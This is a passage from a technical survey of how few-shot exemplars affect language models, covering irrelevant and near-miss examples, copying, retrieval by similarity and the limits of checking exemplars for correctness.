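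When the prompt held only one exemplar, its quality mattered more than its relatedness to the query. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on news text across four translation directions. Using the exemplar that had worked best in trials for every query averaged 27.8 BLEU, while retrieving one by keyword for each query averaged 22.8. With 16 exemplars, retrieval scored higher. A single retrieved exemplar is the model's only demonstration of the task, and a similar source sentence does not guarantee a faithful translation.

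Two newer results conflict on whether unrelated example translations work better than no examples. *Exploring In-context Example Generation for Machine Translation* (2025) compared zero-shot prompting with a fixed set of high-quality examples that had no particular connection to the queries. Translations made with the fixed examples scored 21.6 points lower on COMET, a neural measure trained on human ratings of translations. Ten further experiments with different fixed pairs also scored below zero-shot.

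Raith found the opposite for Llama 3.1. Correct example translations drawn at random from a general dataset improved its output in every language pair, and adding more examples improved it further. Such examples helped Tower little between German and English, and eight of them did worse than none.

The way the model failed may help explain the disagreement. In the experiments with fixed pairs, the outputs were in the right language but often abnormally long, and the model sometimes repeated the same strings for different inputs. That looks more like a problem with the prompt's format, or with stopping at the right point, than confusion about the subject. If so, a different layout might have removed much of the loss. The researchers left the cause for future work, so the 21.6-point loss is good evidence that harmless-looking exemplars can make results worse, but weak evidence that their subject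 was the cause.

### Examples from another task

The strongest evidence against filtering out all unrelated examples comes from Ye and colleagues, who put the same eight examples in front of every query, whatever the task. Each example consisted of an instruction, an input and an output, and each came from a different classification task, such as deciding whether the speaker in a dialogue was an agent or a customer.

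The 119 test tasks, which included title writing and word analogies, came from categories that did not appear in this prefix. The prefix improved the performance of models without instruction training by 34.6 percent on average, and of models with such training by 12.3 percent, compared with using no exemplars. GPT-J with the prefix beat GPT-3 without it, although GPT-3 is about 30 times larger.

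The researchers then altered one part of the exemplars at a time, using GPT-3 on 12 of the tasks.

| Exemplars before the query | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 29.66 |
| Fixed prefix from other tasks | 44.24 |
| The same, with random text as inputs | 44.27 |
| The same, with random words as outputs | 38.30 |
| The same, with random text as instructions | 31.18 |
| Nearest exemplars from other tasks | 44.16 |
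| Four exemplars from the right task | 56.65 |
| Four from other tasks, then four from the right task | 60.21 |

Using nonsense inputs in the examples did not reduce the gain, but using random instructions removed almost all of it. Ye and colleagues suggest that the examples make the model pay more attention to the current instruction. This explanation also fits the finding that a prefix containing only classification tasks improved performance on writing tasks.

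In this experiment, the researchers retrieved the nearest exemplars from other tasks for each query, and the score was almost the same as with the fixed prefix. If a pool has nothing from the right task, ranking it by embedding similarity may not be worth the effort.

Exemplars that resembled the target task could also lower scores. Those from the same broad category, such as question answering, scored 42.4, slightly below the fixed prefix. Ye and colleagues found that the model sometimes copied the exemplars' outputs. When all the exemplars in the prefix had the same answer choices, the average fell from 44.2 to 42.3. The loss was entirely on writing tasks, while classification improved slightly.

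These results are a limited guide to retrieval systems. Every exemplar had its own instruction, so the prompt made clear that the task changed from one case to the next. Many retrieval systems store only inputs and outputs under one shared instruction, which an exemplar from another task could contradict. The models are also old. The prefix lowered the scores of OPT-IML and FLAN-T5, two models with heavy instruction training, and the researchers did not test GPT-4. Later models have also had heavy instruction training, so the large gains with GPT-3 may not carry over to them.

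### When the model falls back on its training

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, suggest why poor exemplars often do little damage. They compared language models with simple classifiers that relied only on the exemplars. One was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among the exemplars' labels.

For each query, the classifiers and three models received the same training examples, which were the nearest by cosine similarity. A human annotator also judged which examples were relevant for 50 queries per dataset. These are the results with ten examples.

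| Dataset | Relevant exemplars (%) | Vote (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic) | 79 | 88 | 89 | 88 | 88 |
| Implicit Prompts (offensive or not) | 76 | 78 | 78 | 71 | 50 |
| News Category (topic) | 66 | 82 | 87 | 86 | 82 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 60 | 72 | 92 | 90 | 93 |
| AuTexTification (human or machine text) | 31 | 59 | 58 | 54 | 52 |
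| SemEval-2019 (sentiment) | 21 | 46 | 70 | 62 | 59 |

The language models did much better than the vote on SemEval-2019, where few exemplars were relevant, but no better on AG News, where most were. Narnoli and Surdeanu attribute this to knowledge stored in the models' weights, which the simple classifiers lack.

They also measured how often a model and the vote gave the same answer, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

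κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two classifiers agree on 80 percent of cases and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the vote was 0.87 on AG News and 0.30 on SemEval-2019. Across the datasets, the correlation between relevance and agreement was 0.73 with ten exemplars and 0.80 with twenty.

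The pattern is plausible, but the statistical evidence is weak. Each correlation is based on only six datasets, so even 0.80 narrowly misses significance at the usual 5 percent level. AuTexTification also shows that when exemplars are poor, models need some ability of their own at the task to fall back on. Its exemplars were poor, but the models did no better than the vote, and none scored far above the 50 percent expected from guessing between two labels. On Implicit Prompts, Qwen did far worse than the vote even though the exemplars were mostly relevant.

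In the same study, Narnoli and Surdeanu ran 50 queries per dataset with ten poor exemplars and again with none (zero-shot). If the models ignored poor exemplars, their answers would be nearly the same both times. Agreement between the two sets of answers, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.05 to 0.98.

Only 7 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset reach a kappa of 0.61, the usual threshold for "substantial" agreement, so the researchers are generous in describing most of these values as substantial to near-perfect. Four of the seven belong to GPT-4o-mini. Poor exemplars often changed the answers of the two smaller models. Kappa measures agreement rather than accuracy, so these figures don't show whether the changes made the answers worse.

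Relevance in this study also required more than a shared subject. One query was a post announcing a stream of the video game Apex Legends. The retrieved posts included complaints about the game's servers and matchmaking, and the annotator marked none of the retrieved posts as relevant. They were about the same subject but didn't help in judging the new post's attitude.

### Irrelevant details and weak examples in agents

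An exemplar for an agent is often a record of an entire task, with many actions and observations, so even a useful one contains plenty of irrelevant text. *DICE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for selecting exemplars that addresses this problem. It divides an exemplar into knowledge that carries over to other tasks and details that apply only to the original task. Those details can influence the agent's next action once the whole record is in the prompt.

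Their method works as follows:

1. A small language model extracts the transferable knowledge from each stored record of a successful task.
2. At every step of a new task, the same model extracts the knowledge that the agent's current situation seems to call for.
3. The system picks the records whose extracted knowledge is most similar to the current need, by cosine similarity.

The derivation starts from information theory and a formula that divides each candidate's score by a sum over all candidates. That sum is the same for every candidate, so the rule picks the candidate with the highest cosine similarity. It differs from ordinary retrieval in the text it compares.

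The example in the paper shows why an exemplar's subject can be a poor guide to whether it will help. An agent was looking for the mother of a Texas businessman who had co-founded Ignite! Learning, Inc. Its first search found nothing, and without DICE it tried longer searches, which also failed. With DICE, it shortened the company's name and found the answer. An exemplar that shows how to recover from a failed search could help here, whatever its subject.

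Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, for all the agents. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several look-ups, the standard agent answered 32.1 percent correctly. Ordinary nearest-example retrieval raised this to 34.7 percent, DICE with a single selection at the start to 36.3, and DICE with a new selection at every step to 41.4. Of the 6.7-point gain over ordinary retrieval, 5.1 points came from selecting again at every step and 1.6 from comparing extracted knowledge instead of the raw text. The experiment varied which records the agent saw but not how much irrelevant text they contained, so it does not measure the harm that such text does.

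DICE scores each exemplar from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the current task. The agent did better in runs where the selected exemplars had a higher average score. In another test, the researchers limited the pool to exemplars that scored below 0.5, and DICE's lead over standard prompting grew. The choice of exemplar apparently still matters when all the candidates are weak.

This comparison tested two ways of using weak exemplars. A cutoff of 0.5 would have emptied the pool and left the agent to work zero-shot. Without a run that used no exemplars, the comparison cannot show whether that would have been better, so it is not evidence against thresholds. The 0.5 also comes from DICE's own score, so it does not translate into a cosine similarity between ordinary embeddings.

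### Where the risk lies

Sorting the results by kind and by baseline shows how few of them bear on the decision to leave exemplars out.

| Exemplars | Kind of irrelevance | Compared with good exemplars | Compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels (Min and colleagues) | Mismatched | 0 to 5 points lower | Usually higher |
| Noisy translation (Agrawal and colleagues) | Mainly mismatched | 31 BLEU lower | Not tested |
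| Shuffled translations (Raith) | Mismatched | Lower | Lower |
| Inputs from web news (Min and colleagues) | Another subject | 3 to 16 points lower in most set-ups | Mixed |
| Fixed translations (*Exploring In-context Example Generation for Machine Translation*) | Another subject | Usually lower | 21.6 COMET points lower |
| Random correct translations (Raith) | Another subject | Not tested | Higher for Llama, mixed for Tower |
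| Fixed prefix, GPT-3 (Ye and colleagues) | Another task | 12.4 points lower | 14.6 points higher |
| Low-scoring agent records (Wang and colleagues) | Mixed | Lower | Not tested |

The risk of misleading the model is greatest when it writes free text and the examples' outputs do not match their inputs. A similarity threshold does not catch these mismatches, because an example's source sentence can be very close to the query even when its translation belongs to a different sentence. The system has to check that the output matches the input before it stores the example.

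The evidence on correct but off-topic examples is mixed, even within translation. A similarity threshold might help there, but a developer would need to test it against zero-shot prompting with the actual model and prompt. The case for a strict threshold is weaker in classification, because unrelated examples still show the labels and the format. Removing them loses that information unless the instruction supplies it.

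The type of model matters too. Models without instruction training depend on exemplars to learn what the task is, so almost any well-formed example helps them more than it helps other models, and a broken one does them more harm. Training for the particular task gives some protection, as Tower's slower decline shows. General instruction training did not stop Llama 3.1 8B from following mismatched exemplars, even when the instruction was clear. But that is a small model from 2024, and its failures may be weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

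## Why can a similar example mislead more than an unrelated one?

A similar example can mislead more because the model is more likely to follow it. A near-miss example is correct and closely resembles the query, but the query needs a different answer or method. The model may copy the example anyway, whereas an unrelated example gives it little to copy. The clearest evidence comes from small models on a simple task. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but each fits only some of the results.

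### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, altered few-shot examples but kept them correct. Their main test used SST-2, in which a model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They changed a sentence's sentiment and updated its label to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled positive, became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled negative.

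Every prompt held 32 exemplars, each with an explicit instruction to do sentiment analysis. The researchers replaced a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of them with altered ones and averaged the results over 100 random runs. As a control, they replaced the exemplars' inputs with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered queries.

| Model | No exemplars | 32 intact | 32 altered | 32 neutral |
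|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

The paper's main text gives 96.4 and 98.2 percent as the starting scores for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but its full results show that these are the zero-shot scores. Both models did far better with no examples than with 32 correct but altered ones.

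The neutral sentences did much less harm, even though a fact about the sun has no correct sentiment label. Of the 15 models tested, 12 scored lower with the altered exemplars than with the neutral ones, and two scored the same. Only Llama-2-13B scored higher with the altered exemplars, at 97.3 percent compared with 95.8 percent.

A few near misses among good exemplars did little damage. Llama-2-7B scored 98.5 percent with a quarter of the exemplars altered, 95.0 with half, 80.3 with three-quarters and 56.9 with all. Retrieval could be a harsher test than random replacement, because it could fill the whole prompt for one query with near misses of the same kind.

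The largest recent models' scores barely changed, but they already scored 100 percent without exemplars, so the task was too easy to reveal much about them. The zero-shot scores are also consistent with a test set of only 110 sentences, in which case the 0.6 points that Qwen3.5-27B lost would be less than one sentence per run. Large size did not always prevent a drop, since Llama-2-70B fell almost 10 points below its zero-shot score.

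### Ordinary examples can mislead too

Qiu and colleagues also ran the same prompts on altered queries. This time the ordinary exemplars did the damage.

| Model | No exemplars | 32 intact | 32 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 58.2 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 46.1 | 93.9 |
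| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 96.7 | 99.8 |

In 11 of the 15 models, intact exemplars lowered accuracy on altered queries below the zero-shot score. Qwen2.5-32B had scored 100 percent on ordinary queries whichever exemplars it received, but with intact exemplars it got most of the altered queries wrong. Its robustness in the first test therefore depended partly on the researchers' choice of queries.

In practice, the bigger risk is probably that an ordinary example misleads the model on an unusual query that looks like it, because example pools usually contain ordinary cases.

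### Logic and arithmetic

The effect was smaller on ProverQA, where the model decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given a list of facts. Qiu and colleagues used eight exemplars with worked reasoning. They added distracting facts and shuffled the premises, but kept the reasoning and the answer the same. If an exemplar included the fact that Alice is a famous musician, they might add that Bob is one too.

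On the easy problems, the alterations caused no consistent loss. On the medium ones, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 72.9 to 68.1 percent. These are the results on the hard problems:

| Model | No exemplars | 8 intact | 8 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
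| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

Most models still did better with altered exemplars than with none. Gemma-4 31B did worse with either kind.

The last test used arithmetic word problems and only Llama-2 models. The researchers added irrelevant numbers to the few-shot examples, such as the weight of some marbles in a problem about how many there are. On complex problems, the 7B model dropped from 50.5 to 28.2 percent, while the 13B and 70B models did not drop. On simple problems, the 70B model lost about six points, but the 13B model gained slightly.

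These two tests are weaker evidence about near misses than the sentiment test is. The altered problems kept the method and answer of the originals, so the harm came from clutter in the exemplars.

### Utility as a change in error

Qiu and colleagues separate an exemplar's correctness from its utility. It is correct if its output is the right one for its input. Its utility also depends on the other exemplars and on the queries:

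utility of exemplar i = R(D without i) − R(D)

Here D is the full set of exemplars, and R is the expected error on a given kind of query. The exemplar's utility is positive if removing it raises the error, and negative if removing it lowers the error, which means the exemplar is harmful. The earlier formula, P(y | e, x) − P(y | x), covers the simplest case, one exemplar and one query, and uses the probability of the correct answer instead of the error.

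A model may rely on some exemplars more than others. The researchers therefore give each exemplar a weight w, with all the weights adding up to 1, and call the total weight of the altered ones m. Removing one altered exemplar changes m to

(m − w) / (1 − w)

Suppose 24 of 32 exemplars are altered and all have equal weight. Then m is 24/32, or 0.75, and removing one altered exemplar reduces it to 23/31, or about 0.742. On ordinary queries, Llama-2-7B's error rose from 5.0 to 43.1 percent as m went from 0.5 to 1. At that rate, removing one altered exemplar would lower the error by very roughly 0.6 points, so that exemplar's utility is about −0.6.

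On altered queries, the error fell from 43.2 to 11.3 percent over the same range, so the same exemplar's utility there is about +0.5. Checking the exemplar's label would not reveal either figure.

### What a similarity threshold would miss

The mean cosine similarity between the altered exemplars and their originals was 0.919 for sentiment, between 0.954 and 0.965 for the logic problems, and 0.859 or 0.878 for the arithmetic problems. A similarity threshold would probably have trouble separating altered exemplars from intact ones, but these numbers do not prove it, because a threshold compares an exemplar with the query, not with its original.

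The two comparisons can differ widely. A cosine of 0.919 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees. If the original exemplar has a similarity of 0.80 to the query, it lies about 37 degrees from the query. The altered exemplar could then lie anywhere from 14 to 60 degrees from the query, a similarity of 0.97 to 0.50.

Qiu and colleagues provide better evidence by ranking the exemplars for each test query, once with the originals and once with the altered versions. For the sentiment data, the two top-eight lists overlapped by 93 percent with BM25 and by 87.5 percent with TF-IDF, another word-matching method. The altered exemplars therefore looked about as relevant to the queries as the originals. But changing "can" to "can't" barely affects a word-matching score, and the researchers did not repeat this test with embeddings. Their encoder was a general RoBERTa model with averaged token vectors,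 and it is hard to judge how high 0.919 is without a figure for unrelated sentences.

Still, a similarity threshold would easily remove the sentence about the sun, which did little harm, and would probably keep many of the reviews that did a lot of harm.

Resemblance itself seems to add to the harm. In a further test, the researchers replaced short sentences with much longer negated ones that looked less like the originals. When they replaced only a small share of the exemplars, accuracy fell less than with more similar replacements. They suggest that a model is less able to discount an exemplar that looks like the rest.

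### A geometry problem with the wrong method

In mathematics, a near miss can carry a whole line of reasoning with it. Chung and colleagues give an example from a geometry test. In the query, triangle XYZ has a right angle at X, with sides XY = 60 and XZ = 80. A line from X meets YZ at a right angle at W, and the model has to find WZ. One solution goes like this:

1. By Pythagoras, YZ = √(60² + 80²) = 100.
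2. The triangle's area is ½ × 60 × 80 = 2,400. It is also ½ × 100 × XW, so XW = 48.
3. In the right triangle XWZ, WZ = √(80² − 48²) = 64.

The retrieved example also asks for a length in a diagram of right-angled triangles, but its triangles all have a 60-degree angle, so the shorter leg is half the longest side. The solution halves 24 to get 12, then halves 12 to get 6.

Given this exemplar, the model tended to reuse the exemplar's steps and reached a wrong answer. A less similar exemplar, whose structure was closer to the problem's, led it to the right approach. The paper does not give the wrong answer, but halving XZ, for instance, would make WZ 40 instead of 64.

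The two questions share much text that is irrelevant to the method. Both begin "In the diagram", describe right-angled triangles, and include code for drawing the figure. An embedding of the question reflects all of this, but the method appears only in the solution, which the system did not embed. Agents can have the same problem when a stored experience matches the wording of a new task but not the steps it needs.

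Chung and colleagues also tested the idea on whole sets of examples. For each query, they built one prompt from the most similar questions in the pool and another from the least similar. They averaged the results over five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

On BANKING77, where the model sorts bank customers' requests into 77 types, sets of similar examples consistently performed best. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective novels, they did worse than sets of dissimilar examples or sets chosen without regard to similarity. This held both for models that reason before answering and for those that do not. The researchers' explanation is that two similar bank requests usually have the same label, while two similar mathematics problems may need different methods.

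The comparison does not isolate the near-miss effect, though. The most similar questions may also repeat one another, so a prompt of them could demonstrate fewer methods. The order of the exemplars could also have affected the result, since the researchers put the closest one first, farthest from the query, and had found that order matters on these reasoning tasks. They show the results only as curves, so the size of the loss is hard to judge.

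### Inferring the wrong rule

One explanation is that the model uses its exemplars to work out what the task is and settles on the wrong version of it. Qiu and colleagues write this as

p(y | x, D) ≈ ∫ p(y | x, h) q(h | D) dh

where h is a hypothesis about the task and q(h | D) is the weight that the model gives it after reading the exemplars. The prediction is an average over hypotheses, and the best-supported ones count most.

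Correct examples can support a wrong hypothesis, as two simple rules show. Rule A is to label a sentence by its overall meaning. Rule B is to find a word of praise or criticism and give the opposite label.

| Sentence | Correct label | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can't say this film is wonderful | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| This film is wonderful | Positive | Positive | Negative |

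If every exemplar is like the first sentence, both rules fit, but a few ordinary exemplars would exclude Rule B. This is consistent with Llama-2-7B recovering from 56.9 to 80.3 percent when a quarter of the exemplars were intact. It also explains why sentences about the sun did less harm, since they contain no praise or criticism and so don't support Rule B. Ordinary exemplars could also support a rule based only on the word "wonderful", which would fail on negated queries.

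The explanation does not fit every model. Altered exemplars should help with altered queries, but Qwen3.5-2B dropped from 39.2 to 15.8 percent when it received them, and Gemma-4 2B dropped from 46.1 to 28.8 percent. With two possible labels, scores that low mean the models were systematically choosing the wrong one.

The idea is also hard to refute, because h can stand for almost any assumption about the task. The researchers call it an explanatory abstraction, not a complete account of the mechanism.

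### A vote weighted by similarity

A second explanation treats the exemplars as voters. Each votes for its own label, and those most similar to the query count most. If exemplar i has similarity sᵢ to the query, its share of the vote is

weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

where τ controls how steeply the weight falls with distance. Take τ = 0.1 and two good exemplars with a similarity of 0.6. If a near miss with a similarity of 0.9 joins them, it gets 91 percent of the vote. An unrelated exemplar with a similarity of 0.1 would get about 0.3 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a near miss could outvote better exemplars while an unrelated one hardly counted.

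Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters sort sentences into two classes with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". The models do this using attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in the text.

1. As the model reads an exemplar, about twenty heads copy the class of the sentence, such as "complaint", to the position of its label.
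2. At the end of the query, about ninety heads compare the query's class with these stored classes.
3. They collect the labels whose classes match, and later layers turn the result into an answer.

The examples act as a kind of vote, but their effect depends more on the class of each sentence than on its wording. When the researchers replaced one example's sentence with a sentence from the other class, the odds between the two labels changed by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with another sentence from the same class changed the odds by only about 8 percent.

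In such a system, a near miss would do harm if the model stored it under the wrong class. If the model stored "I can't say this film is wonderful", which is labelled "negative", as praise, it would associate that label with praise and give it to the next favourable review. Larger models may be better at reading negation, which would help explain why they were more robust.

Against this, Llama-2-7B labelled 93.6 percent of the altered sentences correctly without exemplars, so it can usually read them. It might still read a sentence less accurately as one of 32 exemplars than as the query, but neither study tested that. Gao and Gao also found that when the labels are real words, such as "positive" and "negative", part of their influence comes from what the words mean and bypasses this circuit.

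### Copying the nearest answer

A model may also copy the answer of the closest exemplar, which *Z-ICL* (2022) named the copying effect. The paper compared exemplars with correct labels to exemplars with random labels, and the difference in accuracy was larger when the exemplars were the query's nearest neighbours than when they were drawn at random. A wrong label therefore matters more on a close exemplar. A near miss has the right label for its own input, but copying that label onto the query produces the same kind of error.

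In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which copying an example and following the rule give different answers. The prompt defines four word endings: "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It shows three of the four combinations of size and number on made-up words and asks for the fourth, "big many wug". The rule gives "wug-or-nak". The example the researchers treat as closest is "big one zud = zud-or-um", and copying its endings gives "wug-or-um".

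Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight the correct one, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rule. The researchers trained ten attention heads in a small model that copied to ignore the copied ending, but the model still could not write the correct word. This suggests that a near miss is most dangerous when the model cannot work out the answer by itself. However, the evidence comes from a single artificial task, and the training experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters.

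Training can also encourage copying. *Contrast Matters*, a 2026 study of fine-tuning, found that models trained only with similar exemplars copied more from their prompts than models trained with random exemplars or a mix of both.

Copying from a similar example cannot explain most of the damage in the sentiment experiment, because the researchers altered exemplars at random and did not choose them for their similarity to each query. Copying explains the geometry example better, but even there the model does not seem to copy blindly. In another test, Chung and colleagues kept every question and final answer but replaced the reasoning in all the exemplars with the reasoning from the first. This made almost no difference with 16 exemplars, and with 128 it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points and Qwen3-14B's by 2.5. A model that copied whatever steps it saw would have lost far more. Perhaps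 a model follows steps only when they appear to fit the problem.

In classification, a system can limit copying by including every label in the prompt. In *CLL-RetICL*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared plain nearest-exemplar retrieval with retrieving the nearest exemplars for each label. They also tested their own method, which favours exemplars whose text is close to the name of their own label and far from the names of the others. The figures are average accuracies for Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral Large.

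| Dataset | No exemplars | Nearest | Nearest per label | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.7 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 95.3 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 68.1 | 72.4 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| CARER (emotion) | 57.5 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 72.9 |
| BBC News (topic) | 91.2 | 92.9 | 90.6 | 91.5 |

The largest gain over plain retrieval was on CoLA, where two sentences can be nearly identical even though only one is grammatical. (The paper gives two values for one of the models on CoLA, and using the lower one would reduce 80.8 to 77.5.) Plain retrieval did best on BBC News, where articles with similar wording usually share a topic.

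Balancing the labels also stops any one label from dominating the prompt. Models tend to favour the most frequent label, and *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists this bias among the known causes of unstable answers. The gain on CoLA may therefore not come only from less copying. Similarity still helped. Plain retrieval beat zero-shot prompting on all four datasets, and when Lin and colleagues removed similarity to the query from their own score, accuracy on BBC News fell below that of the per-label method.

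### The weight of the last examples

A similar but misleading example may do more harm in some positions than in others. Gao and Gao found that the attention heads that collect labels give more weight to recent examples, with the last getting about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first. About two dozen other heads make the model less likely to choose the most recent label, and disabling them made the model prefer whichever label came last. The effect of position therefore depends on the balance between these two groups of heads, which could differ from model to model.

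Qiu and colleagues found such differences when they altered 28 of the 32 sentiment examples and varied the positions of the altered ones. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Scattered | First 28 altered | Middle 28 altered | Last 28 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72.9 | 70.1 | 61.0 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.5 | 85.2 | 91.8 | 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1 | 93.6 | 98.2 | 98.9 |

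Llama-2-7B did worst when the altered exemplars were next to the query, as expected from a bias towards recent text. The other two models did best with that order, in which the four intact exemplars came first. With only 16 altered exemplars, both models again did worse when the altered ones came first. Extra weight on the last exemplars is therefore not a general explanation for the harm.

Position also cannot explain why an altered review does more damage than a sentence about the sun in the same place, though it can strengthen or weaken the effect. The results suggest that in a system that puts the closest match last, a near miss would be more dangerous with Llama-2-7B than with Llama-3.1-8B, so the best order has to be tested on the model that will use it.

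## Where do verified examples come from, and what does verification guarantee?

Verified examples come from labelled data, from a model's own solutions that match a known answer, and from programs, proofs and agent runs that pass an automatic check. Most checks cover only the final output, so an example with faulty reasoning can pass if its answer is right. None of these checks tests whether an example will help with a later query. Checking is still very important for systems that retrieve by similarity, because a model tends to repeat a mistake across similar problems, and retrieval can then gather those mistakes in one prompt.

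### What each check covers

| Exemplar | Check | What passing establishes | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled case | A person's label | Someone judged the output correct | Labelling mistakes |
| Model's solution | Match with a known answer | The final answer is right | Faulty reasoning, lucky guesses |
| Program | Tests | It works on the tested cases | Bugs that the tests don't reach |
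| Formal proof | Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | A statement that differs from the intended problem |
| Agent run | Goal reached | The outcome was right | Detours and mistaken steps |
| Model's solution, no known answer | Agreement among repeated attempts | The model answers consistently | Mistakes it makes every time |

Labels rarely come with reasoning. An easy way to add it is to have a model write solutions and keep those that reach the known answer. But a solution with faulty reasoning can pass this check. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 correctly gives 1/4. A similarity search might then retrieve that solution as an example for 16/63, where the same step gives the wrong answer, 1/3.

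*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) defines a false positive as a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. Human annotators looked for missing essential steps and for misunderstandings of a theorem, a concept or the problem, because models were not good enough at finding errors in individual steps. For *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), researchers collected 680 solutions to 170 mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed reasoning had led to right answers, and human reviewers then checked the solutions and refined the list. Both procedures take far more work than comparing a number with an answer key.

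Code can also pass its tests without being correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined a benchmark in which models fix real software bugs. The benchmark's validation skipped test files that the original fix had not changed, which made models look significantly better than they were. The researchers also generated new tests to find cases where a model's fix and the developers' fix both passed the existing tests but behaved differently.

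A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of the reasoning as well as the conclusion, but it cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. For example, subtraction on natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a theorem written with ordinary subtraction in mind may mean something else.

### When similar exemplars share a mistake

In *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of using unchecked exemplars. They took questions from MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, and had GPT-3 write the solutions after the instruction "Let's think step by step". They then added eight of these solved questions to each query, choosing either the most similar ones or random ones. For two other sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and AQuA, they used training questions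 that already had annotated reasoning. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Exemplars | MultiArith (unchecked) | GSM8K (annotated) | AQuA (annotated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 40.7 | 33.5 |
| Fixed, written by hand | 91.7 | 46.9 | 35.8 |
| Random | 86.2 | 47.6 | 36.2 |
| Nearest | 82.8 | 48.0 | 39.7 |

The nearest exemplars did worse than random ones when the solutions were unchecked, though still better than no exemplars, but they did best when the solutions were annotated. The datasets also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of annotation, and the lead over random exemplars on GSM8K is only about five questions out of 1,319.

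Without exemplars, GPT-3 answered 128 of the 600 MultiArith questions wrongly. It still got 46.9 percent of those 128 wrong when given the nearest exemplars, compared with 25.8 percent when given random ones. Zhang and colleagues call this "misleading by similarity".

In one case, a chef has to cook 15 potatoes and has already cooked 8. Each takes 9 minutes, and the question is how long the rest will take. The answer is 7 × 9 = 63 minutes. The retrieved exemplars were also about chefs and potatoes, but their solutions gave the time for all the potatoes instead of the rest. GPT-3 did the same and answered 15 × 9 = 135 minutes.

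With random exemplars, GPT-3 answered 63, even though their solutions were also wrong. One miscalculated (79 − 44) / 5 as 15, and another charged for children who ate free. Neither mistake involved the meaning of "the rest", so the model had little to carry over to the potato problem.

GPT-3's mistakes were concentrated in certain kinds of question. The researchers sorted the MultiArith questions into eight clusters by similarity. GPT-3 had failed on 52.3 percent of the questions in one cluster, compared with 21.3 percent overall. A query from that cluster would retrieve several wrong solutions of the same kind.

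Their method, Auto-CoT, therefore takes one question from each cluster and gives every query the same varied set. Where possible, it chooses questions of at most 60 tokens whose solutions have at most five steps. These limits reduced the average number of wrong solutions among the eight examples from 1.3 to 0.3 on MultiArith and from 3.0 to 1.7 on GSM8K. Auto-CoT scored 92.0 percent on MultiArith, about the same as with hand-written examples. Its accuracy did not drop significantly even when half of its examples were wrong.

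Some mistakes remained. In one of the GSM8K exemplars, a shop has 100 customers on the first day, 150 on the second and 500 in total over three days. The solution gives 500 for the third day instead of 250.

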